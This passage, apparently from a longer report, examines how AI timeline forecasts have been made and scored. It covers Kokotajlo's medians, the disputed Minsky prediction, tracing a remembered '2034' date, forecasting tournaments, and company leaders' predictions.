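Kokotajlo began following AI around 2013, but the group could find no numerical forecast of his from before 2018. The group derived his 2018 median of 2070 from the 30% chance he gave on Metaculus for machines matching human intelligence by 2040, and marked the result with a "maybe" and a question mark. The 30% is consistent with more than one median. The median would be about 2061 if the yearly chance stayed constant from 2018, or about 2070 if he also thought there was a 35% chance that it would never happen and the yearly chance was otherwise constant. The Metaculus question may also have had a lower bar than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but the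 group counts it as equivalent because Kokotajlo was interpreting it that way at the time.

Several of the later entries are also recollections. His August 2021 median of 2029 comes from a remark that begins "When I wrote this story", which he evidently made after his timelines had shortened in 2022. His figure for early 2022 also comes from a later account, in which he says he joined OpenAI in early 2022, whereas the group's own note gives a date late that year. The remembered medians are probably about right, because in November 2020 he had written that he saw roughly an even chance of reaching a "point of no return" by 2030. That statement was about a different event, but he made it at the time, so it is a useful check on his later recollections.

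### Minsky's three to eight years

Finding the original source does not always settle what a forecaster believed. One of the most quoted predictions in the history of AI appeared in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported that Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the field's founders, had told him that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this a little hopeful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common reply.

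Minsky denied saying it. In a study of early AI predictions for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) found two histories of the field reporting that Minsky wrote a rebuttal soon after the article came out. He also found a later interview in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". There are other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach describes following the robot down a corridor while it looked for a block to push off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of the robot, said the team had been changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and had demonstrated nothing. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

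But Minsky's memory of his own views is uncertain too. He later said that in 1970 he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this is from 1981, and the earliest of McCarthy saying anything like it is from 1977. Minsky's published statements from before the article are more optimistic. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, though that is still much longer than three to eight years.

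*Life* did print the prediction, but the evidence against Darrach makes it unsafe to use as Minsky's forecast. Minsky may have explained what he really expected in his rebuttal, but Muehlhauser did not know whether anyone still had a copy. Even careful copying can introduce errors. In the magazine, the machine will "begin to educate itself", while in Muehlhauser's transcription it will "be able to educate itself". The error is harmless here, but in another forecast, starting to do something and being able to do it could be different milestones.

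### Tracing "I read that it would be 2034"

Suppose that in late 2026 someone remembers reading that AI would surpass human intelligence in 2034. The memory could have come from any of at least five sources.

| Possible source | Date | Milestone | Statistic | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's test of his own forecast | 30 December 2025 | Automated Coder | Not stated | Time horizons grow at a steady exponential rate |
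| Epoch AI's GATE model, mentioned in the same post | 30 December 2025 | AGI | Result with every input at its median | GATE's own assumptions |
| Newspaper reports on the AI Futures Model | January 2026 | Superintelligence | Probably one run at Lifland's median settings | The model's assumptions, which the reports mostly left out |
| Poll of 59 leaders of work on AI safety and similar risks | February 2026 | AGI, including physical jobs | Mean of the years they gave for a 50% chance | Capability only, whether or not anyone uses it |
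| Voss's news article | 12 October 2026 | AGI, and also superintelligence | Described as Kokotajlo's median | None given |

The list should also include forecasts close to 2034, since people round numbers. In January 2026, Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was January 2035, and in February 2026, Metaculus's median for the first general AI system was April 2033.

The milestone is the best place to start, because it is part of an article's gist, which readers are more likely to remember than a name or a date. If the reader remembers that AI would take over a company's programming, only Kokotajlo's test fits. If the article was about AI far beyond any human, the January newspapers are the most likely source, followed by Voss's article. If the reader remembers "human-level AI" or "AGI", three of the five fit, and perhaps the newspapers as well, since many readers don't distinguish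 AGI from superintelligence.

Remembering Kokotajlo's name rules out little, because it appears in the December post, the newspaper reports and the October article. Remembering a poll or a group of experts is more useful, because it points to the 59 leaders, or possibly to one of the larger surveys with a different year attached.

A rough publication date is enough to distinguish the October article from the others if a record supports it, such as a message to a friend or a browser history entry. A feeling that it was "a few months ago" is not enough on its own, because of telescoping. The sources from December to February are too close together in time for someone to distinguish them from memory.

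Few readers will remember the statistic, but it can confirm a candidate source. The poll's report gives a median of 2033 and a mean of 2034, so a reader who recalls two adjacent years has probably found the right one. The condition can also help. If the reader remembers that the forecast assumed progress "as fast as is technically feasible", the source is more likely to be one of the AI Futures Project's updates from August 2026 or later, when Lifland and colleagues began stating that condition. None of their medians in those updates was 2034, so the year or the condition must have come from somewhere else.

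If the clues lead to the newspapers, the next step is the model's website, because the articles only report a forecast. The group has since changed the default settings, so the site no longer gives the 2034 date by default, and a reader who checks it now might wrongly conclude that the newspapers invented the number. An archived copy from early January would be better evidence, and so is the group's correction. The version of the correction on the AI Futures Project's own blog opens with a note referring readers to its April update. Copies also appear on LessWrong and at least one other site, but together they count as a single source.

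The clues may instead point to the October article, which Kokotajlo's own statements contradict. In that case, the reader may have remembered the article perfectly and still be wrong about what he predicted.

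## How past forecasts have fared

By 2012, at least 15 published dates for human-level AI had passed without it. But since about 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress.

### The habit of saying twenty years

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. If the forecaster had dated something slightly easier or harder, such as superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart.

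The most common choice, made in 34 of the 95 predictions, was a date 16 to 25 years ahead. A cynical explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes the forecaster's work seem important but cannot embarrass them during their career. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The other 80 could not yet be checked, so the collection shows that forecasters tend to choose dates about this far ahead, but not that those 80 were wrong. Forecasters following this pattern would have named 2034 between 2009 and 2018. In January 2026 it was only eight years away, so the dates behind that month's headlines need some other explanation.

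Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the claim that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They estimated the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the law does not hold.

The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, came from a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that the column Armstrong and Sotala had read as "expert" actually recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups, and the "experts" included Darrach, the journalist who wrote about Minsky. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions by artificial general intelligence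 (AGI) researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The groups were small, but the tendency to predict dates in that range seems to have been strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI.

People who publish dates may not be typical of their field. In the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. His results suggest that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

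### Eighteen months of surprises

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Developments they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

Todd included his own forecasts, mostly made after he joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. According to the Forecasting Research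 Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score 60% or more on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030.

Todd's three other panel forecasts, for time horizons, AI's share of work tasks and company revenue, were within his stated ranges or on course to be. He has argued since March 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, so a finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress is convenient for him. But the benchmark scores are public, and his own misses were large.

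He gives two reasons for them. First, AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he mistook low scores for slow progress. When a score doubles at a steady pace, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, although the first gain looks trivial.

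The largest miss was in mathematics. Respondents to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Murphy and colleagues reported that LEAP's experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or helping to solve, such a problem by 2040. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, though that question also requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

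Armstrong and Sotala had offered a reason to expect errors of this kind. They argued that people can predict "grind", meaning progress that comes from labour and money, fairly well, but can hardly predict insight at all. Todd similarly expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Difficulty in predicting insight is usually a reason to expect delay, but AI crossed this gap much sooner than he had allowed for.

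Some forecasts held up well. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been little. Most expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Revenue grew faster than expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. The lack of an effect on jobs is only weak evidence against an early date for superintelligence, because superintelligence is defined by what AI can do, not by how much people use it.

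### Tournaments and annual surveys

The events had already happened when Todd chose which forecasts to score. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by setting the questions in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of the questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the advances AI later made.

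| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts thought each result was two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but still considered all four unlikely. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million.

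Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat either a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, where expecting little change usually works. Superforecasters may have done badly on AI because they applied the same habit to quantities that were rising quickly. The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it did not clearly beat the trend formula.

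The researcher Jacob Steinhardt got a similar result from a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made the best-calibrated predictions. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

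People who already expected rapid progress have done better. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, mostly its followers. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
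|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, soon revised to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, soon revised to 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
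| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, and their figure for the end of 2025 was higher than the one Todd gave months later for the end of 2026. They did worse outside the benchmarks. Their revenue forecast was too low, partly because the figure they started from was several months old. But even tripling the true figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion, which was still too low.

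### Company leaders as witnesses

The heads of AI companies see models that outsiders can't test, so their forecasts may contain real information. But they also have an incentive to predict early dates, because investors, customers and staff are easier to attract if the technology seems about to bring major changes.

In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. His previous date for AGI had been 2029. Morris (2024) noted in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* that Musk was then trying to raise billions of dollars for his AI company, xAI, and that his predictions about self-driving cars and flights to Mars had been too early.

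No such AI had appeared by the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, accuses Musk of quietly moving the date from 2025 to 2027, and says that Musk's errors always help his share price. The date did move, but the milestone also changed, from "smarter than any one human", which could mean almost anything, to superhuman ability at every digital task, which is close to superintelligence. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, also has a reputation at stake. Todd points out that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, correctly predicted AI's success in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

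Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Counting from publication, 3,000 days ends in December 2032, 3,500 in April 2034 and 4,000 in September 2035. The phrase is compatible with 2034, but Altman did not name that year, and claims that he did may be based on someone else's calculation.

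Altman's later statements are hard to compare with it. In September 2025 he told the newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Fortune's headline turned this into the much stronger claim that AI will surpass human intelligence. In the same interview he said that in "another couple of years" AI could plausibly make scientific discoveries that people could not make alone, which to him would start to feel like superintelligence. That is a lower bar than outperforming the best humans at virtually everything. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is dated June 2026 and calls this his boldest prediction yet, but a note at the end says a version of the story first appeared nine months earlier. In September 2026, according to Marcus,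 Altman said that a year before he had not thought superintelligence was coming in the short term. That contradicts what he had told *Die Welt*, unless he meant something more demanding by "superintelligence" this time.

### Why a public ledger disagrees with Todd

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse impression of company leaders. The website's 4 September issue listed 11 forecasts, five of which it had settled. It counted one as a hit, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Musk's prediction for 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by then, and one about radiologists by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

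The two assessments can both be right because the ledger records whether a claim came true by its deadline, while Todd measures how far off the predicted date was. If a leader predicts that something will happen within six months and it takes a year, the claim is a miss in the ledger. By Todd's measure, that leader did far better than a superforecaster who expected it to take ten years.

The ledger is also a selection of predictions described as the "loudest", which tend to be the boldest and come due first. A forecast that AI will do something by next year fails as soon as the year ends, but a forecast that human-level AI is a decade away, like AI researcher Yann LeCun's, which is listed as pending, can stay open for most of that decade. Most of the misses early in such a project will therefore come from optimists. Five results are also too few to estimate anyone's accuracy, because one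 hit in five is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 72%.

Grading a forecast also requires interpretation. In 2016 Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The ledger tests this by counting radiologists in the United States, whose number rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The increase refutes the advice about training, but it does not show how well AI reads scans. A forecast's grade can therefore depend on the test chosen, because AI could reach a milestone defined by ability without changing employment.

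### What a good score leaves open

Even accurate forecasts of next year's benchmarks are little help in predicting when superintelligence will arrive. Among AI Digest's 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose dates for advanced AI are far apart partly because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is. Two forecasters who differ in this way could agree on every benchmark score for the next two years and still disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive.

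A simple calculation shows how much a correct short-term forecast supports a long-term one. Suppose one theory implies superintelligence around 2030 and gives a benchmark result a 60% chance, while another implies 2045 and gives the same result a 50% chance. If AI achieves the result, someone who found the theories equally likely should now give the first a 55% chance. Ten independent successes like this would raise that to 86%. But benchmark scores mostly rise together, so ten of them may provide no more evidence than two or three independent tests.

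The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament supports the same conclusion. Its organisers found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. The questions were about risks rather than dates, but they required a similar extrapolation from the near future to the distant future.

It is easy to convert a forecast's score into a new date, as with *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they revised this to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, these events would come 28 to 44 months after publication, with superintelligence near the end of 2028. Superintelligence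 would arrive at the end of 2034 if progress averaged just 28% of the scenario's pace.

The calculation that makes 2034 look far too late assumes that the scenario is right about everything after 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo had graded revenue, benchmark scores and similar quantities, but nobody has yet been able to grade the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which is the step that people with later dates dispute. Stretching the scenario's timeline to match the 65% pace put that step between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

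A forecaster who has been accurate about one subject may not be accurate about another. Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story he wrote in 2021. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the story's technical predictions were accurate, including chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but that most of its political and cultural predictions were not. Nardo argues that AI's development will depend increasingly on politics and the economy. If so, forecasters who were good at extending technical trends may lose some of their advantage, particularly in predicting whether governments or companies will slow AI down.

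Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and markets. These would show sooner which group's forecasts are becoming less accurate. The next questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts 9%.
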